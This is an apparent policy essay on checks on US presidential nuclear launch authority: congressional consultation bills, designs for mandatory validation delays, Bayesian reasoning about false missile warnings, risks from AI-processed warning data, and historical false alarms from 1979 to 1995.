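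The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack", a phrase that Betts and Waxman do not define. If a conventional attack counts, most of the first uses American strategists have planned for would need no certificate. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the rule itself, but Rudesill points out that a president can revoke an executive order at any time, even orally and in secret. He also thinks two officials are too few, because the review would leave out the State Department and the intelligence agencies. He would prefer a statute requiring the president to use the National Security Council's normal process whenever time allowed.

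### Who has the constitutional power?

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise and regulate the armed forces, and control public spending, and it makes the president commander in chief. Its framers wrote that Congress would "declare" war, rather than "make" it, so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Lawyers on both sides accept this much, but they disagree about whether the first use of a nuclear weapon starts a war or is one way of fighting it.

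Stone argues that a nuclear first strike would start a new war, because a conflict that had threatened American armies in Europe would within hours threaten the United States itself. Stone therefore believes the decision to run that risk belongs to Congress. Other defenders of a statute limiting first strikes argue that if Congress can refuse to build a weapon, it can also attach conditions to its use. They can cite *Little v. Barreme*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1804 that the seizure of ships during hostilities with France had gone beyond what a statute allowed. Mulligan warns that such early cases concerned whom the president could attack and may offer little guidance on which weapons the president could use.

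The opposing view is that choosing a weapon is an ordinary command decision. The legal scholar Robert Turner argued that Congress could no more forbid the use of a weapon already in the arsenal, at least in defence, than it could order a unit from one hill to another during a battle. Supporters of presidential authority also rely on the *Prize Cases* of 1862, which upheld Lincoln's blockade of the South because a president must "resist force by force". But Congress had passed no law on the matter when Lincoln acted, whereas Mulligan points out that a president who broke a first-use statute would be defying Congress.

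That difference matters under the test courts normally apply, which comes from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills. A president's power is weakest when he defies a law, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives that power to him alone. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down a statute for invading the president's exclusive power over military operations. He also found no precedent that settled the nuclear question, partly because judges usually dismiss such disputes without deciding them.

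The argument for involving Congress looks strongest when nobody has attacked the United States and the president wants to start a nuclear war. It is weaker when an enemy is attacking American territory, even with conventional weapons. S. 192 also applies in that case, so it carries a greater legal risk than Moniz and Nunn's plan, which exempts self-defence. The 2017 version of the bill forbade the president to use the armed forces for a first use. S. 192, the 2025 version, withholds the money instead, which reduces the legal risk a little. Congress has limited wars that way before, as when it cut off funds for combat in Indochina from August 1973. But it cannot use its spending power to take away a power the Constitution gives only to the president.

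A rule involving cabinet members raises a separate problem. Mulligan notes that even requiring the president to consult the secretary of defense might undermine the president's place at the top of the military. Requiring the secretary's signature would be more open to that objection.

Stone's committee faced another obstacle. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let a single chamber overturn an executive decision, and a committee is smaller than a chamber. Lawyers debated the plan at a November 1985 conference, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Allan Ides described it as a congressional ban that a committee could lift, and considered it constitutional. John Norton Moore thought the committee's role unconstitutional and doubted whether Congress could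 enact the ban at all. The Los Angeles Times' *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First* (1988) opposed presidential first use but also objected to the committee, arguing that a small committee has no more right than one person to put the whole nation at risk.

A vote of the full Congress has the firmest legal basis but takes the longest, while a group small enough to meet within the hour might have no lawful power to refuse consent. Moniz and Nunn's council doesn't need that power because it only gives advice.

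No court would settle any of this during a crisis, so a statute's effect would depend on what officers and government lawyers believed when the order arrived. Sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains, and was first written down in a National Security Council paper of 1948. A law would give a reluctant officer firmer grounds for objecting. The president's lawyers might reply that the law was unconstitutional, and the officer would then have to choose between two legal opinions. Rudesill accepts that no statute is guaranteed to stop a president determined to ignore it.

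### Time, secrecy and party

The most common practical objection is that a president could not reach legislators in time. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations answered it at the 1985 conference by pointing to US commitments to its allies. Before using nuclear weapons in Europe, NATO's commander would have to consult the alliance's political authorities and defence ministers, which would take many hours and perhaps days. Frye argued that if there was time to consult foreign ministers, the Speaker of the House could be consulted too. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would also have left time for consultation.

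Some evidence, however, suggests that legislators would be hard to consult in time. Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Arms Control Association, 2018) reports that key advisers often did not hear about emergency conferences in time, both in exercises and during real missile launches by North Korea and others, and that sometimes none of them joined the call. If officials whose job is to answer such calls miss them, legislators scattered around the country would surely do worse.

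But those were sudden alarms, and almost every proposal exempts them from requiring Congress's involvement. Blair's evidence is a stronger objection to the part of S. 192 that requires two particular officials to confirm an attack. For a deliberate first use in a long conventional war, Frye's answer still seems right if only a small group of leaders is involved. It does not help S. 192 much, because explicit authorisation from the whole Congress could take from hours to months, by Rudesill's estimate.

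Secrecy also depends on how many people are involved. The intelligence committees have handled plans for covert operations since the 1970s, and Frye considered their record good evidence that legislators can keep secrets. Rudesill uses the covert action statute as a model for a nuclear one. A handful of leaders could probably learn of a planned strike without exposing it, but a declaration of war that expressly authorised nuclear use would be very hard to hide from the opponent. A later section considers how an opponent might react.

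Partisanship could distort the decision. Leaders of the opposing party might refuse a justified request, or accept an unjustified one for fear of looking weak. When the president's party controls both chambers, a majority vote may add little to his own opinion. Stone knew that some opponents of nuclear weapons expected Congress to approve first use too readily. He answered that a committee able only to refuse or agree could not make a strike more likely. That is slightly too optimistic, since a hesitant president might find it easier to go ahead once others shared the blame. Frye accepted that legislators might strengthen a president's inclinations.

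Deference to the military may be a bigger problem than party loyalty. Representative John Garamendi, a co-sponsor of H.R. 669, writes in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026) that Congress has come to rely on military leaders' views on how to use nuclear weapons, and that its structure amplifies hawkish voices. He has served on the House Armed Services Committee for years, so his complaint is informed, though hardly neutral. If he is right, congressional leaders consulted by telephone in a crisis would be inclined to trust the briefing they were given.

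### What a consulted legislator would need to know

In 1962, President Kennedy briefed a few congressional leaders moments before he announced the naval quarantine of Cuba, and they protested strongly. According to Frye, Kennedy later reflected that they had had little chance to weigh the options, and that with more time and information they would have reached the same conclusions as his advisers.

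Frye told the story to argue for earlier consultation, and it does support that. But it also exposes a weakness in consultation, because if legislators given the president's information tend to reach the president's conclusion, their agreement is reassuring only when the information is right. Dumbacher thinks the main danger of AI in this field is that it feeds inaccurate information into intelligence or command systems. The president, the secretary of defense and the Speaker might all read the same software-written summary and make the same mistake.

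Adding people to a consultation achieves less than adding sources of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five leaders has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a warning is false. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If they all read the same summary, and its contents lead them all to succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 per cent however many leaders join the call. A real group would fall somewhere in between.

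A legislator would therefore need to see the separate pieces of evidence that the software had merged. After a warning of attack, the legislator would need to know which satellites and radars reported a launch, which ones should have seen it and did not, and whether an analyst had looked at the original data. For a pre-emptive strike, the legislator would need the intelligence reports themselves, any agency's dissent, and the innocent explanations that analysts had considered. A single confidence score would not be enough in either case. The briefer should also identify which parts of the assessment AI had produced and how often the same system had been wrong in tests and exercises.

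Questions about the decision itself matter as much. Legislators would want to know what conventional weapons could achieve, how the opponent would probably respond, and what the United States would lose by waiting another hour or day. A president with a good case could easily answer the last question. In a deliberate first use, having very little to lose by waiting would be a strong reason to keep talking.

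Few members of Congress could judge such answers unaided, so they would need cleared staff who did not work for the president and had studied the warning system beforehand. Legislators would also need the kind of training and access that Senator Gillibrand's AI bill prescribes. H.R. 3564 would not provide it, because it only requires the secretary to send them a certificate. Moniz and Nunn come closest to proposing it. Besides the annual briefings, they want Congress to demand reports on cyber threats to early warning and on how accurately intelligence agencies could identify the source of an attack. Their 2019 list does not mention AI, but a report on how warning software performs in tests would be a natural addition.

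## How would a mandatory validation period work?

A mandatory validation period is a minimum time between a warning or an order and the execution of a strike, during which people must check the evidence. Legislators, officials and analysts need this time to examine the evidence separately, and neither S. 192 nor H.R. 3564 provides it. Any such rule must specify when the period starts, who can shorten it, and what launch crews do if they hear nothing more. Designs differ on whether the strike is then cancelled or goes ahead.

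### A wait before a first use

The simplest design is a fixed wait, such as 24 hours, between the president's order for first use and its transmission to the crews. During the wait, only the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM would hold the order, so a communications failure would leave the weapons unfired. The president could withdraw the order at any time. If he died, the order should lapse and his successor should make a new decision, since deterrence does not require carrying out a dead president's first strike.

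If the waiting period began with the order, a president could give the order in the first days of a crisis, let the period run out, and then strike without delay whenever he chose. The order would therefore need to expire, as the certification in H.R. 3564 does after seven days. It would also help to start the period only when reviewers have received the evidence and the target list, and to restart it if either changed significantly. A president in a hurry would then have a reason to hand over the evidence.

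Another design requires a second confirmation, so the order lapses unless the president repeats it after an interval. Under a fixed wait, an order given in anger goes ahead unless he revokes it, which would mean admitting a mistake in front of his generals. If he has to confirm it, he can drop the strike by doing nothing. Repeating the order might also expose an error in transmission. A second confirmation would add little if the same people gave him the same briefing twice, so analysts who had no part in the first briefing should give the second.

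A drawback of both designs is that a 24-hour wait could forfeit a strike meant for damage limitation, which means destroying the opponent's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they can do. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for Congress, describes cases in which even hours matter. North Korea might be about to move its missile launchers out of their bases to places where they are harder to find. In a conventional war, Russia or China might be steadily disabling the systems the United States uses to locate targets. But losing the chance to strike matters only if the opponent was really going to fire and the strike would have worked, and the reviewers would be checking both claims.

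Someone would still need the power to end the wait early if the opponent attacked first. If the president alone held that power, the wait would barely constrain him. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could hold it jointly and use it only if independent types of sensors confirmed a nuclear attack.

### Ordering retaliation now and firing later

Delay is harder to arrange when missiles may already be on their way. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) considers four possible outcomes of an attack warning, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, wants to prevent two of them: a launch in response to a false alarm, and a failure to answer a real attack because the president was unsure. He thinks presidents are prone to both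 errors because they believe they must launch immediately or do nothing.

He also proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president orders a retaliatory strike that submarines, airborne bombers and any surviving land-based missiles will carry out a few hours later. If the warning proves false, the command system is still intact and the president cancels the strike. If the attack is real and kills the president, the crews carry out the order. If the president and his communications both survive, he can change the order to fit what has happened.

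The strike therefore goes ahead if no further order comes. Winnefeld distinguishes this from Russia's reported "Dead Hand", an automated system for retaliation, because under his plan a president has made the decision. He also answers the objection that the president can already call back a bomber strike, saying that bombers carry only a small part of the force and are rarely on alert.

Under Winnefeld's proposal the delay is optional, so a president who felt certain could still launch at once. This is a serious weakness where AI is involved, because a false alarm with a high confidence score might make the president certain enough to see no reason for delay.

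Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues go further in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), proposing that "decide under attack" replace "launch under attack". They argue that having the option to launch promptly pushes a president towards acting on a warning, because he expects to be blamed for indecision. A validation period would be mandatory only in a version like theirs, which removes the option of immediate launch. They would let the president choose which forces to prepare. He might keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side over a possible false warning, or send them up if he feared for the missiles.

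Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt a mandatory validation period because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They advised Congress to prepare advisers better and make communications more resilient, so that a president would feel less need to launch promptly.

### Waiting for a detonation

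Alan Phillips proposed a shorter delay with the opposite default. Phillips and Starr (2006), in *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, call it "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation". It relies on recognizing a warning as false when the predicted arrival time passes and nothing explodes.

As Phillips describes it in *No Launch on Warning*, the procedure would begin much as it does now, but the president's order would be conditional. Perhaps half of the launch code would go to the silos at once, and the crews would prepare to launch but stop before turning their keys. If automatic sensors reported a nuclear explosion at the predicted time, commanders would send the rest of the code without consulting the president again. If the rest of the code did not arrive within a set period, the order would lapse and the crews would stand down.

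The president would already have given the order, so his death in the first explosion would not prevent retaliation. Phillips thought the missiles could launch within about a minute of the first detonation. He argued that no attacker could time warheads from widely separated silos well enough to destroy the whole force in that minute.

He is less sure about a burst high above the atmosphere, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a wide area. In the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning*, he concedes that damage to satellites may be a weak point in his case, but argues that an attacker would have to be sure of complete success and that the pulse would not reach submerged submarines.

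Phillips's design protects against false alarms but gives the president little more time to deliberate. The president still has to choose a response while the incoming missiles are in flight, and the retaliatory missiles launch almost as soon as the first explosion is reported. If a single warhead had exploded by accident, or an attacker had disguised where it came from, nobody would have time to find out before the launch. A "decide under attack" policy would allow several hours to investigate.

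### Delay built into the weapons

A president could suspend any of these procedures. Phillips counted it as an advantage that an executive order could instantly restore launch on warning, but a rule so easy to reverse would not restrain a president in a crisis. Taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting, builds the delay into the hardware. Crews might remove batteries or guidance units, pin open a switch inside a casing that takes time to open, or cover the silo lids with earth and rock that only heavy machinery could clear. The most radical version is to store the warheads away from the missiles.

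The delay would start when someone ordered the missiles back to readiness, and even the president could not shorten the work of restoring them by much. If the president died or lost contact, missiles still off alert would stay that way. Several presidents and candidates have sympathised with the general aim. According to the National Security Archive, George W. Bush warned as a candidate of the risks of keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the nuclear posture while in office.

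Chambers and colleagues give two main reasons against de-alerting. In a crisis, both sides would race to restore their missiles, and Russia might be tempted to strike before the United States had finished. Crews who no longer trained for daily readiness would also lose skill and be more likely to make mistakes in a crisis. Phillips accepted part of this. He thought that both sides would need equal delays, that governments would demand intrusive inspections, and that it would be extremely difficult to inspect submarine missiles in an acceptable way. He therefore recommended waiting for a detonation before launching, as the quicker reform.

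De-alerting only the silo missiles would avoid having to inspect submarines, and *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* argues that submarines at sea make this safe. But a president could still order a first use from a submarine. De-alerting would work as a check on first use only if it covered every weapon, including those meant to guarantee retaliation.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Such a block could stop software from bypassing a step that a person should take, but it would not slow a person who had accepted the software's advice.

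The table compares the designs. No bill or proposal discussed so far specifies the fixed wait or the second confirmation, so those rows show one workable version.

| Design | When the clock starts | Who can stop or shorten it | If the president dies or loses contact | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait before first use | Reviewers receive the order and evidence | President can stop it; two officials can shorten it if they confirm an attack | Order lapses | President's silence lets the strike proceed |
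| Second confirmation | President gives the first order | President can stop it; nobody can shorten it | Order lapses | Cancellation |
| Decide under attack | President gives a delayed order after a warning | President can cancel or change it; Winnefeld would also let him launch at once | Crews execute at the set time | Execution |
| Retaliation after detonation | President gives a conditional order after a warning | A reported detonation ends the wait | Crews fire if the rest of the code arrives | Cancellation |
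| Lower alert | Someone orders missiles back to readiness | President can stop it; the physical work limits how far anyone can shorten it | Missiles still off alert stay there | No launch |

### What people would check

A delay helps only if people use it to check something they could not have checked before. Some checks on a missile warning take minutes, while others need most of a day.

The quickest way to check an alert is to look at the raw sensor data. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant at a Colorado base in 2028 who used to compare each alert with his sensor's settings and unprocessed output. New machine-learning tools no longer let him see that output, and he has less than two minutes to report. A validation rule would therefore have to require the software to keep the original data and show it on request, because an extra hour would not help the sergeant if he could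 see only the alert.

A second check is whether the satellites and the radars agree, as the standing rule on independent sensors requires. AI could weaken that rule without anyone changing it. If one program processed both feeds, or used the satellite report to interpret a faint radar return, a single error could look like independent confirmation. The checkers should compare the feeds before the software merges them. In a long conventional war, they might have only one feed because the enemy had damaged the satellites or the radars.

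Intrusion is much harder to check quickly. Falcone and colleagues describe two kinds of spoofing, the insertion of false data. They expect a major nuclear power to try to hide incoming missiles, to shorten the president's time to respond, and a terrorist group or a weaker state to try to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between others. Hostile code may also have entered through a supplier years earlier. Specialists could search the system logs for signs of tampering, but would be unlikely to finish in half an hour. Asking staff at a radar station, over a separate line, what they see on their own screens would be more useful in that time.

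The AI system needs checking too. Real missile attacks are so rare that developers have to train warning software partly on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. Software trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Checkers should therefore ask whether the event resembles anything in the training data, whether the software has recently been updated, and whether the system has made this kind of error in tests, which must be run beforehand. A February 2026 roundtable, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), produced a proposal for a special testing regime covering deliberate attempts to fool the software and the performance of people and AI working together. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds current methods for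 assessing AI reliability in nuclear communications opaque.

Analysts' dissent can easily be lost before it reaches the president. According to Global Zero, NORAD and STRATCOM have to report their initial confidence as "no, medium or high". That scale leaves no room for an analyst's view that the radar is faulty. A better rule would send the president any reasoned objection along with the rating. The objection should come directly from the person who made it, because a summary might soften it.

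For a deliberate first use, reviewers would have two further claims to test. The first, in a pre-emptive strike, is that the opponent is about to attack. Chambers and colleagues want such intelligence vetted and presented with its sources, reliability and possible biases. They think false positives would do limited harm because early signs are meant to start planning, not a strike. That argument no longer holds if a president uses the same signs to justify firing first, so firing should require stronger evidence than planning.

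The second claim is that the strike would succeed. Reviewers should ask how many launchers the United States has located, how long ago it located each one, how many weapons would probably survive, and what those weapons could do to American or allied cities. Chambers and colleagues judge that the United States could not be confident of disarming Russia or China, so a claim that a strike would do so would need an unusually good explanation. Reviewers should also ask what the plan leaves out. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders menus of options that neglect more creative solutions, and a review confined to the menu would not find them.

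### One false warning, minute by minute

Suppose an intruder inserts false missile tracks into the data that warning software merges. The software then reports, with high confidence, a large Russian attack whose first warheads appear to be thirty minutes away. In the table, the timings for the early stages follow Global Zero's, and the president has the full twelve minutes. Under the "decide under attack" option, he is assumed to set the strike for four hours after the first alarm.

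| Minute | Launch under attack | Decide under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | False tracks appear; warning teams report high confidence | The same |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president | The same |
| 9–21 | He hears his options and orders land-based missiles to launch | He hears his options and orders a strike for minute 240 |
| 23–26 | The missiles leave their silos | Crews prepare, and nothing has left |
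| 30–35 | No warhead lands, and nobody can recall the missiles | No warhead lands, and officers call the supposed targets |
| 35–60 | The missiles reach Russia from about minute 53 | Analysts find that the original radar data shows nothing; the president cancels |

With launch under attack, the warning is found to be false at about minute 30, a few minutes after the missiles have launched. By then Russia's warning system would be correctly reporting an attack, and Russian leaders might fire before the American missiles arrived. With decide under attack, the president cancels the order three hours before it would take effect. The software, the officers and the president make the same mistakes in both columns, but the delayed order leaves time to discover them before anything irreversible happens.

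If the false tracks had shown submarine-launched missiles fifteen minutes away, the president would have had very little time to choose an immediate launch. The shorter warning would hardly change his position under a "decide under attack" policy, because the hours for checking come after his order.

If the attack were real, waiting would leave the president worse off in one respect. Many of the land-based missiles would be destroyed by minute 35, although simulations in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* left roughly 100 to 200 of them intact. The president would, however, know that the attack was real.

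### If contact is lost before anyone can cancel

Decide under attack can fail if a false signal convinces the president to give the delayed order and he then cannot reach the crews to cancel it. They would fire at the set time even though no attack had occurred. Winnefeld acknowledges this danger but considers the odds minuscule. He says it would take a false warning, a launch order, and either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor at hand.

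This argument is persuasive if the events are unrelated accidents, but less so if one attacker causes them. Falcone and colleagues describe an adversary who sends a convincing false signal through several systems and then cuts communications. They reply that because no warheads have landed, the alternative links would be undamaged, and commanders would have hours to use them. The attacker would have to block every route to every submarine for all those hours.

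An incident on 24 November 1961, which Phillips recounts, offers some support to both sides. The American bomber command lost all its links to the missile warning headquarters and the three warning radars at the same time. The routes were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had cut the lines. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders then radioed a bomber flying near the radar in Greenland, and its crew confirmed that there had been no attack. The system had fewer independent routes than its designers believed, but commanders were able to improvise one.

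Communications are far more varied now, but some hidden connections may remain. The Nautilus Institute warns that official test methods may overstate how reliable nuclear communications would be in wartime. Blair, who wanted to abolish both first use and launch on warning, thought the same reform had to include a command system that could survive an attack and keep working.

The default makes the problem worse. A submarine captain holding a delayed order would expect hours of silence if Washington had been destroyed, so silence caused by the attacker's interference would look to him like confirmation that it had been.

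Present policy allows a president to wait and give no order, which would avoid this danger. In a false alarm, "decide under attack" is therefore safer than an immediate launch but more dangerous than waiting. It is better than waiting only if a real attack kills the president before he has given an order. Winnefeld thinks that advantage is considerable, because it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor.

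The best fix is probably to add Phillips's condition to Winnefeld's delay, so that crews would carry out the delayed order only if they had also received an authenticated report of a nuclear detonation. The attacker would then have to fake an explosion as well as a missile launch. However, a real attack might destroy the means of sending those reports, and the crews would then not retaliate even though the president had wanted them to. Sending the reports directly to the submarines from several kinds of sensor would reduce that risk but not remove it.

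The rule could also make a strike easier to cancel than to order. If only the president can cancel and has a stroke 40 minutes into the delay, a strike ordered because of a false alarm could go ahead and start a war. The vice-president and the head of STRATCOM could each carry codes that can stop a delayed strike but not start one. Nobody can call back a missile after launch, but if one of them wrongly cancelled a strike during a real attack, a surviving president or successor could issue a new order.

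## When does more time make the decision more accurate?

A warning system can raise an alarm when no attack is under way (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). A validation period should catch false positives without adding many false negatives. Whether it does depends mainly on what new evidence reaches the decision makers while they wait.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

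Suppose, for illustration, that an attack begins on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. This chance of an attack, before anyone has looked at the evidence, is called the base rate, or prior. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, or about once in three years. An alarm from this sensor has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, because false alarms outnumber detected attacks by about 100 to 1.

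Counting cases is the easiest way to see why. Over ten million days, attacks begin on 100, and the sensor detects 99 of them. Nearly all the other days are quiet, but 0.1 per cent of them still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are therefore real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

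The alarm has raised the estimated chance of an attack almost a thousandfold, but that chance was very low to begin with. If a screen shows "99 per cent confidence", officers need to know whether that figure is the sensor's detection rate or the chance that this alarm is real.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. If the second sensor should have detected any real attack but reports nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

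Extra time makes the judgement more accurate only if independent evidence arrives during it. A second report derived from the same data repeats all 99 correct alarms and all 10,000 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is correct stays at about 1 per cent. Ten such reports, or a day spent rereading them, would not change that chance.

Real sensors may be only partly independent, and even a small overlap in their faults makes confirmation by a second sensor much less reliable. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second, such as an error in a shared processor. About 1,000 false alarms would then pass both checks, and the chance that a doubly confirmed attack was real would drop from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the shared fault caused only one in a hundred of the false alarms, the chance would be about 47 per cent.

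Requiring two independent sensors to agree lowers the share of attacks detected from 99 to 98 per cent, but it reduces false alarms from one quiet day in a thousand to one in a million. The second sensor may take some minutes to report, and a validation rule would have to delay the decision until it does.

The base rate changes with politics. If a severe crisis raised it to one day in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. If the second sensor detected nothing, the chance would fall back to about 1 per cent. No country has attacked another nuclear power with nuclear weapons, so nobody can measure the base rate. Two advisers who disagree about it could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm.

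American warning officers have dealt with far more false indications than the example assumes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 calls in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to assess detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine calls over the same 18 months. Officers took four events to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none to the conference that brings in the president. None of the alarms was an attack. The two senators, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained that the system picked up other sources of heat because it had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch.

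### Four false alarms

The table covers four of the best-documented false alarms. In each of them, people had minutes rather than hours to find the error.

| Date | Cause | What exposed the error | How long it took | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack entered NORAD's live system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Doubts within a minute; a verdict in six to eight | Mainly a rule requiring a check of sensor data |
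| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted NORAD's messages | No sensor data, and numbers that made no sense | Minutes to disbelieve; 32 to end the conference | Judgement found the error; rules prolonged the alert |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | An officer doubted a five-missile attack | Under five minutes | One person's judgement |
| 25 January 1995 | A research rocket resembled a Trident missile | Its course, and probably satellite data | About ten minutes | Unclear |

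The 1979 false alarm looked like a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre. All four displays showed data from the same NORAD computer system, so they were not independent confirmations, though they could have been mistaken for them.

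Satellites and some radars also sent their data directly to the other centres. In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officials at those centres noticed contradictions within sixty seconds. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. A threat conference judged the attack false in under six minutes, although a short chronology, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes checking the raw satellite data as standard procedure, so the outcome did not depend on one unusually sceptical officer.

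Officers could reject this alarm within minutes because they did not need to know its cause. Test software had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the live display, so the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, a training tape, a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980).

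Wright adds that officers were sceptical from the start because Soviet-American tension was low that morning, and that an unrelated missile launch at the same time would have made the situation much more serious. Such a coincidence was quite possible. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that four months later, on 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise included a real missile launch whose possible impact area appeared to include the United States.

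In June 1980 the false data looked much less like an attack. NORAD constantly sent the other centres test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 land-based ones, while the Pentagon's screen showed something different. NORAD's own screen was clear because its data came by another route, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other centres were receiving.

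Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because there were no sensor readings. Bomber crews still started their engines within two minutes as a precaution. According to Podvig's reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD had assessed the data as false by 2.40 a.m., but the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat conference at 2.49, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2.57.

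Those last 17 minutes brought more activity but hardly improved accuracy. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the duty officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and thinks the officers were following their checklists even though they had good evidence that the alarm was false. His reading fits what happened on 6 June, when the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the Strategic Air Command continued its alert for 13 minutes after the others had ended their conference. A new rule later required the command's duty officer, in most circumstances, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

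Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information to compare in 1983. He commanded the centre that validated warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. The system reported one launch, then two, and eventually five. Forden and colleagues guess that high clouds over an American missile field reflected sunlight into one satellite's sensors, and that new reports came as different clouds caught the light. All five reports came from a single satellite with the same view of the sun, so the later ones added very little evidence.

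Petrov had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew the system had flaws. A 2001 reprint, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, says he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess. According to Physics Today, the ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union then apparently positioned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both at once.

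Petrov's argument was sensible, but it depended on the false alarm showing only a few missiles. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles. Podvig doubts that either the Soviet or the Russian system worked that way. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he said the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. If he is right, Petrov was one of several barriers to nuclear war, and others remained after him.

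The 1995 alarm involved a single rocket, launched from Norway to study the northern lights. By Petrov's reasoning, there was even more cause to dismiss it, but Russian officers had a theory that an attack could begin with one missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. The rocket's speed and height resembled a Trident's, and it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow.

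In this case, waiting did bring new evidence, because the radars could follow the rocket as it flew away from Russia. Forden and colleagues also infer that Russian satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, although those satellites could not watch the oceans for submarine missiles. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes. If the attack had been real, a Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow while they waited. The quickest check might have been to find Norway's advance notice of the launch, which had not reached the radar operators.

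It is unclear how dangerous this incident was, or who resolved it. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached him, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten. According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there was "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

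Forden concludes that satellite data settled three of the four cases. That supports the lesson from the calculation, since an independent source helped more than further discussion of the first alarm would have. However, these are all cases in which people caught the error, and none involved an enemy trying to deceive them or disable their sensors.

The incidents cannot show how much an additional hour would improve accuracy, because the officers did not choose how much time they had. An experiment could test this by giving trained teams the same simulated warnings with either ten minutes or several hours to respond. Some teams in each group would receive independent evidence and others only repeated reports. The scenarios would need to include real attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise a team that never launched would get a perfect score.

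### Deliberate first use is a different problem

A president considering a deliberate first use needs to know what the opponent intends and whether the strike would work, rather than whether missiles are in the air. More time may not settle either of the first two questions.

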